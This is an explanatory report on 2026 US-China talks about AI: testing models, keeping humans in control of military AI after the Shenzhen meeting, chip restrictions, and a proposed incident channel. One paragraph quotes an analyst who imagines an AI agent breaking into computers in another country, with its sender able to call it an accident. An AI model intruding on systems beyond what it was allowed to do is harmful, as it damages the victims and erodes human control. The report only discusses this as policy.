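On 10 November Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

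Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The main result was the understanding about human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent described on television the next day. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions AI safety risks and human control but no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither government has explained how it would apply the understanding or check that the other was complying, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

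It is unclear whether the separate exchange due by November took place or whether the incident channel has opened. After the Shenzhen meeting, China said both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

The competition has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

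A working incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said a likely use would be reporting an AI agent that had broken into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. The victim would also have to believe that the break-in was an accident, though a government that had sent the agent deliberately could claim the same thing.

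By Patell and Guest's standards, these talks are mostly "cheap talk", since an aggressive government could take part as easily as a restrained one. They could still help the two governments negotiate commitments that an aggressive government would find harder to make, and help each notice when the other was losing confidence. But the understandings announced so far concern accidents, testing and human control, not what either state would do with a very large lead.
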